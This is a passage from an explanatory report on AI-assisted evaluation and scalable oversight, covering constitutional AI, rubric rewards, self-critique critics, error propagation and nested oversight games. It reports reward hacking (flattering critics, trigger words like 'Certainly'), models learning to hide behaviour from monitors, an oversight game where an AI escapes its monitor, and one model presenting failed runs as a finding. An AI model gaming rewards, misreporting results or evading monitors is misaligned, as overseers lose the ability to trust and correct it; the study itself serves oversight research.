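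The announcement described work that was just starting. Trębacz and colleagues later called CriticGPT unsuitable for practical deployment, so it probably never became a routine part of labelling, though a later model may have.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in 2026, do not show whether people compared answers with the help of critiques during training. In the system card, which covers the model's safety and testing, OpenAI lists alignment improvements that range from the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The phrase shows that OpenAI changed its grading, but not who or what does the grading. According to a summary of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the training used other AI models for supervision, which could mean scoring answers, filtering data or watching for misbehaviour. It is reasonable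 to infer that AI evaluates some of the training.

### Constitutional AI

Much earlier, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harmfulness. Instead, people wrote a short list of principles, the constitution, and a model applied them in two stages.

In the first stage, the model answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies, criticized each answer based on one principle, and rewrote it. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app, then criticized this as an invasion of privacy and withdrew the advice. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

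The second stage was an early form of RLAIF. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request, and another model judged which was better according to a principle. The judging model's probabilities for the two answers became the label for training the reward model. If it gave the first answer 80%, the reward model learned to predict an 80% preference for that answer. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were too close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

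People still compared answers for helpfulness, and the reward model learned from both kinds of label. The experiment therefore replaced human labels only for harmlessness, where the researchers could describe much of what they wanted in a few sentences.

Anthropic has since extended the approach. When it published a much longer constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Anthropic did not disclose what share of Claude's reward comes from such rankings or how often people check them.

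### Rubrics as rewards

A constitution applies to every request, whereas a rubric can list what a good answer to one particular request should contain. Developers can turn it into a reward with a simple formula:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for the Python function from earlier sections gives 5 points for making n separate lists, 3 for working when n is zero and 1 for brevity. The faulty version, `[[]] * n`, meets only the last two criteria and earns 4/9, or 0.44. If the judge overlooks the shared list, the reward rises to 1. Even a perfect judge would give a reward of 1 if the rubric's author had not thought to include the criterion for separate lists, because the faulty version meets the other two.

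AI can write the rubric too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a language model a question and a reference answer, and asks for weighted criteria categorized as essential, important, optional or pitfalls. The prompt describes the reference answer as "not necessarily exhaustive", so the model also has to produce criteria that the answer does not suggest. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), people use their knowledge of the field to develop rubrics with a model's help. A model then judges each output and marks where any failure occurred, so that training can concentrate on that part. This feedback resembles a critique, but it goes to the training algorithm instead of a person.

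In a small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on complex instructions, using rewards from a Gemini model that checked each answer against about seven expert-written criteria. On 81 requests kept out of training, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The answers also became a third shorter, so the model was not gaining points by writing more.

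But the researchers tested ten versions of the model on those same 81 requests and reported the best one, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too large. The average reward on the training requests also began to fall after the third of five passes through the data.

Some systems limit how much the judge has to decide. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge scores some criteria itself, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 with a short reason. For others, it only finds the relevant value in the answer and passes it to a program. If the task is to estimate a distance, the judge might extract "42 km" and the program would compare it with the correct distance. The judge can still extract the wrong value, but it cannot give a wrong answer credit for a convincing explanation.

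A judge may also give credit for a fact that an answer only hints at. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about the facts an answer should supply. A separate reader first tries each question without seeing any answer, and a model rewrites questions that fail this screening. The questions are meant to be answerable from a response that states the facts, but not from their wording alone.

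### Kimi K2's self-critique reward, step by step

Moonshot uses tests and answer keys to reward Kimi K2 where it can. For creative writing and open-ended questions, it uses a self-critique reward, in which the model ranks its own answers. The model first learns to judge answers during the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data.

The critic, which is Kimi K2 itself, receives three kinds of rubrics. Core rubrics apply generally and cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone without flattery. Prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. They forbid answers that open by praising the user or the question, and answers that explain why they are good. Without the second rule, a policy could learn to win comparisons by telling the critic how good its answers are. Moonshot's data team also writes rubrics for particular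 kinds of request.

The policy writes several answers, and the critic compares them in pairs to produce a ranking. Suppose a user asks which of two cities to visit in March. Answer A picks one and gives a reason. B does the same but starts with "Great question!" C describes both cities without choosing, and D does that after praising the question. The critic might rank them A, B, C, D, from best to worst. Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but the critic may otherwise weigh them against its own standards for a good answer.

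**The score.** Moonshot does not explain how a ranking becomes a number. One simple method would be to use the share of comparisons each answer wins, which gives A a score of 1, B 0.67, C 0.33 and D 0. The training algorithm then tries to make the following quantity as small as possible for each answer:

(r − average r − τ × log(new probability / old probability))²

where r is the answer's score and τ controls how far the policy moves. The quantity is zero when the new probability equals the old one multiplied by exp((r − average r)/τ). The average score here is 0.5, so with τ at 1 the algorithm aims to make A about 1.65 times as likely as before and D about 0.61 times as likely. Because each score is relative to the group, a flaw that all four answers share has no effect. If both cities flood every March and no answer mentions it, A still gets the full reward.

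Moonshot keeps updating the critic during training with the policy's latest answers to checkable tasks. For example, if the critic ranked a faulty Python function above a correct one, a test could expose the mistake. Using recent answers trains the critic on the kind of work the current policy produces. Leike and colleagues favoured training assistants alongside the agents they help to judge for the same reason.

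Moonshot expects this practice to improve the critic's judgment on subjective tasks as well. That is plausible for shared skills such as following an argument or noticing a contradiction, but it is less clear why catching bugs would make a critic better at judging whether a story is moving. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on a public leaderboard, after more than 3,000 blind user votes. Users evidently liked its answers, but they were judging the whole model, so their votes don't isolate the contribution of the self-critique reward.

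Moonshot reports that, as a side effect, the model may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics favour direct, decisive answers and penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot attributes part of the problem to a rule against hedging, but neither of the two prohibitions in the published list mentions it. In the example, a fifth answer saying that the choice depended on the weather might have been the most honest, but the critic would have had reason to rank it low.

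### Generative reward models

A generative reward model, such as Kimi K2's critic, writes out a judgment, often with reasoning, instead of returning only a number. The developer derives the reward from that judgment.

Moonshot used generative reward models much more widely for its next major model. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the reward models supplement automatic checks in evaluating chat, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artifacts. For instance, a test can establish that a web page loads, while the reward model assesses how it looks and whether it contains the right amount of detail. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task so that the policy cannot succeed by exploiting the quirks of one.

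For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek went further and dropped conventional reward models. It scores tasks that are easy to check with simple rules or tests. For other tasks, the policy acts as its own generative reward model, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek trains a specialist model for each domain this way, then trains the final model to imitate them.

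DeepSeek reports that this gives "highly robust scoring" and better performance with a minimal set of human annotations. In describing the method, DeepSeek does not give the number of annotations or compare the results with those of an ordinary reward model. The robustness claim most needs evidence, because models readily accepted their own wrong answers in the experiments described earlier.

### Testing the finished model

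After training, developers look for harmful behaviour that training introduced or failed to remove. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated red-teaming, in which AI systems try to provoke forbidden answers, and jailbreak tests by staff and outsiders. It also repeated attacks that had worked in earlier rounds. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra responded more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests taken from real use and human red-teamers.

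AI also helps decide what to examine. OpenAI describes LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most useful data for a safety evaluation. Like other forms of routing, it saves effort but can keep evaluators from seeing failures that the AI misses.

In its published tests of Kimi K2, Moonshot used a program called Promptfoo to generate the attacks and analyse the responses. It tested each combination of topic and attack strategy with only three prompts, or six where the program supported both English and Chinese. A model that failed 20% of the time on some combination would pass all three prompts about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

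In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring a model during training but suggest that developers may not want to train on the monitor's verdicts. A model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it could learn to hide its bad behaviour. By this reasoning, a developer that uses one AI judge to reward a model should use a different one to audit it.

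The first step in preventing misalignment, according to the same document, is "amplified oversight", meaning better ways of overseeing a model. The second is to use that oversight to guide the model's behaviour, and the third is to work out which tasks need it for the model to behave well in general. Shah and colleagues do not plan to rely purely on people to oversee sufficiently powerful systems, because oversight gets harder as models become more capable and operate faster and at larger scale. They call the approach exploratory. The document describes what Google DeepMind intends to do, so it is not evidence that the company trains Gemini this way.

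### How much human labelling still matters

DeepSeek's account is the best support for the view that AI feedback has made human labelling marginal. Tests and answer keys are used to reward checkable tasks and a model is used to reward the rest, which leaves little for people to label. Some answers are also too difficult for most evaluators to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and few paid labellers could assess solutions at that level. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that frontier models are "now contributing to the development of their successors", though this covers much more than evaluation.

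However, counting labels understates what people contribute. For Kimi K2, people annotated some of the training data, wrote rubrics and difficult instructions, and composed the first prompts for safety training. Programming rewards drew on human-written tests. Moonshot also selected high-quality examples by hand and mixed them into reinforcement learning so that the model would not forget them. Some of the preference data used to train the critic may also have come from people, although public datasets of this kind often contain AI labels.

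Each human decision can also affect far more of the training than before. An evaluator who dislikes hedging changes only the labels on the answers they see, while a rubric that penalizes hedging affects every answer the critic ranks with it. This is how a preference for clear answers could make Kimi K2 overconfident in general. So as developers use fewer labels, the accuracy of the remaining ones matters more.

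The public evidence therefore suggests that people still set much of the standard, but there is less evidence that they check how AI applies it. OpenAI's human red-teamers look for harmful answers; they don't check whether a reward model ranks thousands of ordinary answers as people would. Moonshot and DeepSeek describe how their critics produce rewards, but don't report how often people reviewed the critics' judgments during training or agreed with them.

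## How errors pass from one level of evaluation to the next

A flaw that one assistant misses can affect every model that people train with its help. Suppose people train an assistant to check short Python programs, and nobody notices that it approves `[[]] * n`, the faulty code from earlier sections. A second model learns to create lists this way because the assistant never flags the error. People then have the second model write tests for a third model's much larger programs. Some of the tests build their expected results with the faulty code, so they reject correct programs and pass programs that contain the same bug.

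An evaluator could also discover the mistake if they saw a test reject a program that plainly works and traced the problem to the shared list. Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether developers can set up the training so that small mistakes shrink.

### The argument by induction

In Leike and colleagues' argument by induction, each well-aligned agent makes its successor well aligned. The argument holds only if reward modeling produces aligned agents when the evaluation is good and the accumulated error stays within some bound.

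It isn't enough for each agent to be almost as well aligned as the one before, because small losses can add up. Suppose each round of training adds an error of its own, a, and passes on b times the assistant's error:

error(k) = a + b × error(k−1)

With a at 1% and b at 0.5, the error never exceeds 2%. With b at 1, it grows by one percentage point per level without limit. With b at 1.5, it reaches 13% by the fifth level. The induction therefore works only if b is below 1 and the resulting bound is low enough to be acceptable. The experiments with human evaluators in earlier sections stop at a single assistant, so we can't estimate b from them.

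### An illustration with missed flaws

A simple model with invented numbers makes the condition more concrete. At each level, a person working alone catches a share h of the flaws. The assistant has learned from the evaluations one level down, but the new agent's flaws are harder to find, so it catches only 0.72 times the share caught there. If the assistant is equally likely to catch the flaws the person notices and those the person misses, then the two together catch

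c(k) = h + (1 − h) × 0.72 × c(k−1)

The first level has no assistant, so c(1) = h. If h is 0.3, the second level catches 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.72 × 0.3, or about 45% of errors.

| Share of flaws caught | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person catches 30% at every level | 30% | 45% | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Person catches 10% at every level | 10% | 16% | 21% | 23% | 28% |
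| Person catches 30% at first, then nothing | 30% | 22% | 16% | 11% | 0% |
| Person catches 30%, but the assistant finds only the same flaws | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the first row, setbacks shrink by about half at each level. If a failed training run sets one level back 20 percentage points, the next level loses about 10 and the one after that about 5. In terms of missed flaws, this is the earlier formula with b at about 0.5. The error is bounded, but the bound is high, since about 40% of flaws are still missed.

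The third row uses the same assistants but has no new human judgment after the first level, so the share of flaws caught shrinks by 28% at each level, towards zero. Even a weak human contribution prevents this. In the second row, the person catches only a tenth of the flaws without help, but the share caught settles at 28%.

The model leaves out false alarms and assumes that assistants always find a smaller share of flaws than the evaluations they learned from. An assistant that learned to recognize kinds of flaws nobody had shown it could have a factor above 0.72, or even above 1.

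### Why the human signal has to be independent

Leike and colleagues expect the person to do a smaller share of the evaluation as the levels increase and to leave more of the details to automated systems, but they still expect the person to take part. In the model's terms, h may fall but should not reach zero. They compare the method to a company in which managers evaluate their staff with the help of other teams. The user is involved throughout the hierarchy, teaching employees to do their jobs and managers to evaluate them.

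An evaluator who could catch 30% of flaws alone, but who defers to the assistant whenever it raises no objection, catches none of the flaws the assistant misses.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) mathematically analyses a related process, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs after a verifier has filtered them. The model improves at first because the filter removes noise, but in the long run it converges on the knowledge built into the verifier. The model can therefore learn from a good verifier, but a biased one draws it away from the truth. More rounds of training do not remove the bias, because the process has no other source of information.

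### When the levels share mistakes

The last row of the table shows the effect of correlated errors. The assistant has learned from people's judgments and finds only flaws that a person would have found without help, so adding levels brings no improvement.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. If each new agent is more capable than the assistant that helps evaluate it, the assistant could penalize correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

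Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that training can make systematic mistakes worse. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker with deliberate errors. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed final accuracy. When the checker approved every answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word, and its accuracy levelled off below the level reached with an accurate checker. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote code-like text with an invented result, and its accuracy fell to near zero.

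The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much harm it caused. One version accepted answers that were somewhat too high or too low, while another accepted errors in only one direction. The second version made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model's answers consistently in the same direction. Testing an assistant's average accuracy before using it to train the next agent may therefore miss the most harmful errors.

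Some errors persist because the checker never reports them. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a small "student" model whose answers go to a checker. The student then trains on corrected versions of the answers that the checker rejects. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, no correction follows. Under their theoretical assumptions, the long-run error has a floor of roughly

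student's initial error rate × share of wrong answers the checker accepts

If the student is wrong 30% of the time and the checker accepts 40% of those wrong answers, about 12% of all answers remain wrong however long the process runs.

The same GPT-4o-mini checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, presumably because the larger student's mistakes were subtler. The factor of 0.72 in the illustration represents this kind of loss.

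In the training experiments, the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Training made the students worse whichever model supplied the corrections, so these experiments did not test the predicted floor. Each experiment was also run only once. But the gap is large, and a developer who measured progress only with the checker would not have seen it.

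Leike and colleagues suggested that the agents at different levels might share parameters or even be copies of one agent. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) warns that a model that checks its own answers can raise its reward by checking more leniently instead of writing better answers. Without a safeguard, the checker drifted towards approving almost everything, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

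### Critiques of critiques

One way to add levels is to have each judge review the judgments from the level below. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that criticizing a critique is easier than writing one, and that this holds at higher levels too. For instance, a long proof may be hard to check, but a critique of it has already picked out the steps that matter.

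One experiment used 32 annotators, all college graduates, and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Two people each answered a question and explained their reasoning. A first-level critic read both answers, wrote a critique and chose an answer. A second-level critic read two of these critiques along with the original answers, and a third-level critic read two second-level critiques along with the earlier critiques and answers.

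The researchers then used harder questions, on which a Qwen model outperformed the annotators. They replaced the people at the lower levels with this model, and a person judged only the last step.

| Work being judged | Person answering alone | First-level critique | Second-level critique | Third-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's, high-school mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| People's, English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
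| Qwen 7B's, harder mathematics | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Qwen 72B's, harder mathematics | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| Qwen 7B's, harder English reading | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| Qwen 72B's, harder English reading | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

When people judged other people's work, accuracy rose at every level, and they usually took no longer at the higher levels. When they judged AI work, the first level helped a great deal, but accuracy fell at the third level in three of the four cases. In the fourth case, it fell at the second level and then recovered. In ten of twelve comparisons, people were still more accurate than the AI outputs they were judging.

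Each of the 64 questions counts for about 1.6 percentage points. The rise from 91% to 94% in mathematics is a difference of two questions, and most of the reversals are differences of one to three, so neither the continued gains nor the declines are certain.

Part of the improvement comes from more people working on each question. Wen, Lou and colleagues accounted for this by comparing each critique with a majority vote that took about the same total effort. For second-level critiques of people's work, the advantage over the best such vote was four points in mathematics, but at most one question in each of the other four subjects. In high-school mathematics, the third level scored 93.8%, compared with 91.2% for a vote among second-level critics.

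The design also makes the higher levels easier than they would be in practice. A third-level critic could see the question, two answers and four critiques, and could choose the answer by using them to solve the problem. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the person could have judged the last critiques without understanding the work below them, which supervising a much more capable AI might require. Multiple-choice questions also have only a few possible answers, while a real program or proof can be wrong in ways nobody has listed.

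Before the tests on AI work, the researchers removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because they needed varied answers to compare. This excluded the mistakes that the model makes every time, which are the most likely to pass through several levels of evaluation.

The experiments with AI at every level give a better idea of what happens to shared mistakes. Most models gained little or nothing from criticizing their own answers, at any level. Qwen 2.5 14B improved slightly on mathematics problems that it usually got wrong, from 31.7% accuracy for its answers to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% for the three levels of critique. Some of this rise may be due to chance, because the researchers picked problems with poor first answers, and some of those answers may have been unusually bad.

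When the Qwen model received two correct answers, its first-level critique reached the correct answer 98.4% of the time. This fell to 55.5% when one answer was wrong and 1.1% when both were. The figures were similar at the second and third levels. A mistake that appeared in both inputs therefore almost always passed to the next level.

The experiments measure whether extra levels help someone judge fixed answers. Because nobody trained a model on these judgments, the experiments don't show whether a policy would learn to produce answers that mislead the evaluators at every level.

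### Nested oversight as a series of games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how likely a whole sequence of AI overseers is to succeed. It models each level as a game between an overseer and a more capable system that tries to evade it. If the overseer wins, the more capable system becomes the trusted overseer at the next level.

The researchers had language models play four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge has to pick the correct side. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape its monitor.

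Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as an overseer and one as the system being overseen. Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section on a different scale. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a 400-point lead gives a 91% chance of winning. The researchers then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. For nested oversight, they divided the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system into equal steps and multiplied the chances of winning each step.

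Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer but add more chances to fail. Suppose a game gives overseers an advantage of 800 Elo points over equally capable opponents, and each point of general ability adds one point to a system's rating as an overseer and one to its rating as an opponent. If the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, the overseer has a 50% chance of success with a single step. With two steps, it has a 91% chance of winning each game and an 83% chance of winning both. The overall chance rises to 88% with four steps but falls to 87% with eight.

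In a game that gives overseers no advantage, adding levels makes oversight less likely to succeed. Against a system 400 points more capable, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two. Recursion therefore helps when overseeing is sufficiently easier than evading oversight. Recursive reward modeling similarly depends on evaluation being easier than production.

For a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight with the best number of steps would succeed about half the time in Debate and roughly 9–14% of the time in the other three games. The Debate figure is close to what a judge would get by guessing. The models they tested spanned only 274 points, so these estimates extend the fitted lines well beyond the data.

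The researchers played only single steps and calculated the rest. They acknowledge that errors at one step could make errors at the next more or less likely, which multiplying separate probabilities cannot capture. The calculation also treats any system that loses to its overseer as fully trustworthy afterwards. It estimates the risk of outright failure somewhere in the sequence, but reflects little of the risk from small undetected flaws that build up from one model to the next.

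### Ensembles of judges

Leike and colleagues suggested dampening errors by using several agents at each level and by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them.

The first works best when the agents make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten AI judges choosing the better of two answers. They used the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

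where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the effective number is about 3.5. The figure describes how much statistical information the votes contain, so it does not by itself predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

More accurate judges from different companies were even less independent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance, and their effective number of independent judges was only 1.4. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on that dataset, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less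 accurate, the combined group did best.

Combining different models can also help in monitoring and training. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes an experiment in which three different monitors did 2.4 times as well as three copies of one monitor with the same computing power. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. A developer could therefore build the assistant from a different model than the agent it helps to train, though even different models tend to share mistakes when they are very capable.

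### Agents that look for errors

The same survey describes a medical system in which AI agents check cases in tiers modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. The lower tiers stopped up to 24% of individual agents' errors from compounding, and removing those tiers reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tested. This is direct evidence that extra checks can keep some errors from spreading, but most errors still got past the lower tiers, and the system did not use the results to train successors.

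A critic may not need to be as capable as the model it corrects. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from a weak model improved a stronger model's answers, and that training the stronger model on the improved answers raised its scores. Reliable gains depended on good critiques, so the method filters out poor ones before training, though errors can get through the filter too.

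### Fresh human audits

Developers can also keep checking new outputs with a source that does not depend on the assistant. Egashira and colleagues tested this by replacing their flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker at every tenth training step largely repaired the runs that had levelled off too early. The run that had collapsed still collapsed at that rate, and recovered only with the perfect checker at every second step.

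The accurate checks usually didn't remove the habit that the flawed checker rewarded. Instead, the model learned to include the trigger word and also solve the problem. The flawed checker then approved every answer, so the model learned only from the accurate checks.

Collecting new judgments between rounds of training also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained a reward model in each of four rounds, using new comparisons of the policy's latest answers. A larger reward model made these comparisons in place of human evaluators. The policy exploited the reward model's errors less over the rounds but did not stop, and most methods improved little after the third round. Keeping the comparisons from every earlier round worked much better than using only the latest ones.

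The starting policy for each round also mattered. Policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploitation, even with a better reward model. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable, but it limited how much the policy could improve. A better assistant at a later level might therefore fail to undo a habit an agent had already learned, unless developers also retrained the agent from an earlier version.

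In both experiments, the fresh judgments were correct by definition. But human auditors make mistakes, and on the hardest tasks they may need the same assistant they are supposed to check. Auditing without the assistant keeps their judgments independent, but they can then find only flaws that people can recognize on their own.

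## Whether assisted evaluation can keep pace with models stronger than the evaluator

As models overtake experts in more fields, recursive reward modeling depends on how far assistants can extend what people recognize on their own. The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. Checking work is easier than producing it, so people can judge some work they could not have done themselves.
2. Critics get better as the models they check get better.
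3. A critic can reduce a problem to single points, which a person can settle without understanding the whole.

If these premises hold together, an evaluator could supervise a much more capable model. For example, a programmer who could not have written a large program can still run a test that a critic suggests and see the program fail. The premises are less likely to hold where no such test exists.

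### When checking is easier but still too hard

Although checking work takes less effort than producing it, checking can still take more time than an evaluator has. Suppose checking always takes 2% as long as doing the work. A report that took 500 hours would take ten hours to check, but a project that took 50,000 hours would take 1,000, or about half a working year. Assistants would have to do most of the checking for the larger project.

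Evaluators' skill is also limited. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared supervising a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". The comparison leaves out assistants, but a child with adult helpers would still have to decide which of them to believe.

Some mistakes in expert work are easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If a critic showed the evaluator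 one run that stopped at the limit, the evaluator would see that the finding was wrong without repeating the experiment.

Claude Fable 5.1 made a different kind of mistake when it designed a graphic for Epoch. It had many examples of the house style, but it included too much information for the chart to communicate well. The problem was the chart as a whole, not any single label. People could still judge it easily because they could take in all of it at once, which they can't do with a very long report or a large program.

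### Flaws that do not come down to one point

Suppose a model forecasts the cost of a project by multiplying ten estimates, each of them 10% too high. The forecast will be about 2.6 times the correct figure (1.1¹⁰), but an evaluator who examines any one estimate will find it reasonable. A critic could object that all ten err in the same direction. To check this, the evaluator would need an independent view of most of the estimates, which is close to redoing the forecast.

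Omissions are easier to verify when the critic points them out. An evaluator who is told that a safety plan doesn't cover stolen passwords can search the plan and confirm it. But checking any single point can't show that the plan is complete, so the evaluator has to treat the lack of further criticism as evidence that nothing else is missing. That evidence is unreliable because critics sometimes detect flaws they don't report, as the experiments on summaries showed.

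Point-by-point checking can justify rejecting an output more easily than approving it. One confirmed flaw may be enough for rejection, but approval requires some confidence that the critic would have found any serious flaw. Training needs both, because a policy learns from the answers that evaluators prefer.

A research direction may be a poor choice even if the proposal for it contains no false statements. One proposal, written by a model, was to test whether an AI trying to evade a monitoring system could learn anything useful from running inside it, for instance from the system's response times. The experiment might run as planned and still be a bad use of several months. To judge the proposal, a reviewer has to estimate how likely the effect is, how much it would matter and what else the researchers could do with the time.

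### Testing judgment on research proposals

That proposal comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models can judge AI safety research. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship program at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated the proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals from the 45 questions the team kept.

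Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
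|---|---|
| Before discussion, any level of confidence | 53% |
| After discussion, any level of confidence | 49% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the researchers' initial preferences showed almost no shared judgment. Discussion did not increase their overall agreement, but it seems to have made their strong confidence more meaningful. The last figure is based on fewer than 20 pairs of proposals.

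Baig and colleagues limited the benchmark to preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion and that had a gap of at least two points. They also included pairs of proposals written for different questions, which gave them 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

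The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, and all were within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

These results count against the premise that critics improve along with the models they check. Larger models had earlier written better critiques of summaries, but general progress since then has not clearly improved models' judgment of research directions. Fable 5 did improve when allowed to reason more, from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest.

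Part of the problem is a bias that developers might be able to correct. The researchers told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models focused on this anyway, and their accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points when the researchers hid the question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18. Guessing would score about half, so a score that low suggests a consistent error. If a model with this bias supplied training rewards, the policy would learn to write proposals that answered the question neatly, whether or not they were good research.

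The test also has limits as a measure of people. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* calculated that researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 had used few tokens and could not search the web. The published schedule supports the calculation, with 150 minutes for 15 proposals. The researchers and Fable 5 might both have done better with more time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record the researchers' preferences, which may differ from what would have worked.

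### What an assistant could settle

Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A critic could help in all of these cases by quoting a sentence or citing a paper, which the researcher could check in a few minutes.

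Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. A critic can supply arguments on these questions, but there may be no passage or test to settle them. So the premise about single points seems to hold for about a third of the disagreements and fail for more than two-fifths. The rest had other causes or concerned how far a proposal answered its question.

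*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness in research proposals written by models. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, which were compared with papers that people published in 2026. In blinded reviews, experts rated the proposals below the papers, with the smallest gap for presentation and the largest for expected success. Proposals with ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas and not opportunities that people had missed. Presentation, which is easiest for an evaluator to see, is therefore a poor guide to expected success, which matters most.

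In Epoch's tests, Hong and colleagues found models stronger at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgment. On average, the two leading models met 65% of the criteria for an employee's work, so a person still had to find and fix the mistakes.

Epoch has since tested six newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks. High benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that an evaluator could accept a model's work without checking it.

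### When a program checks the proof

Mathematics is the clearest case where people can rely on work they could not have produced. AI systems have proved major open problems and written many of the proofs in formal languages such as Lean. Every step of a formal proof is explicit, and a program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. The evaluator doesn't need to follow the argument, and it makes no difference how persuasive or honest its author is.

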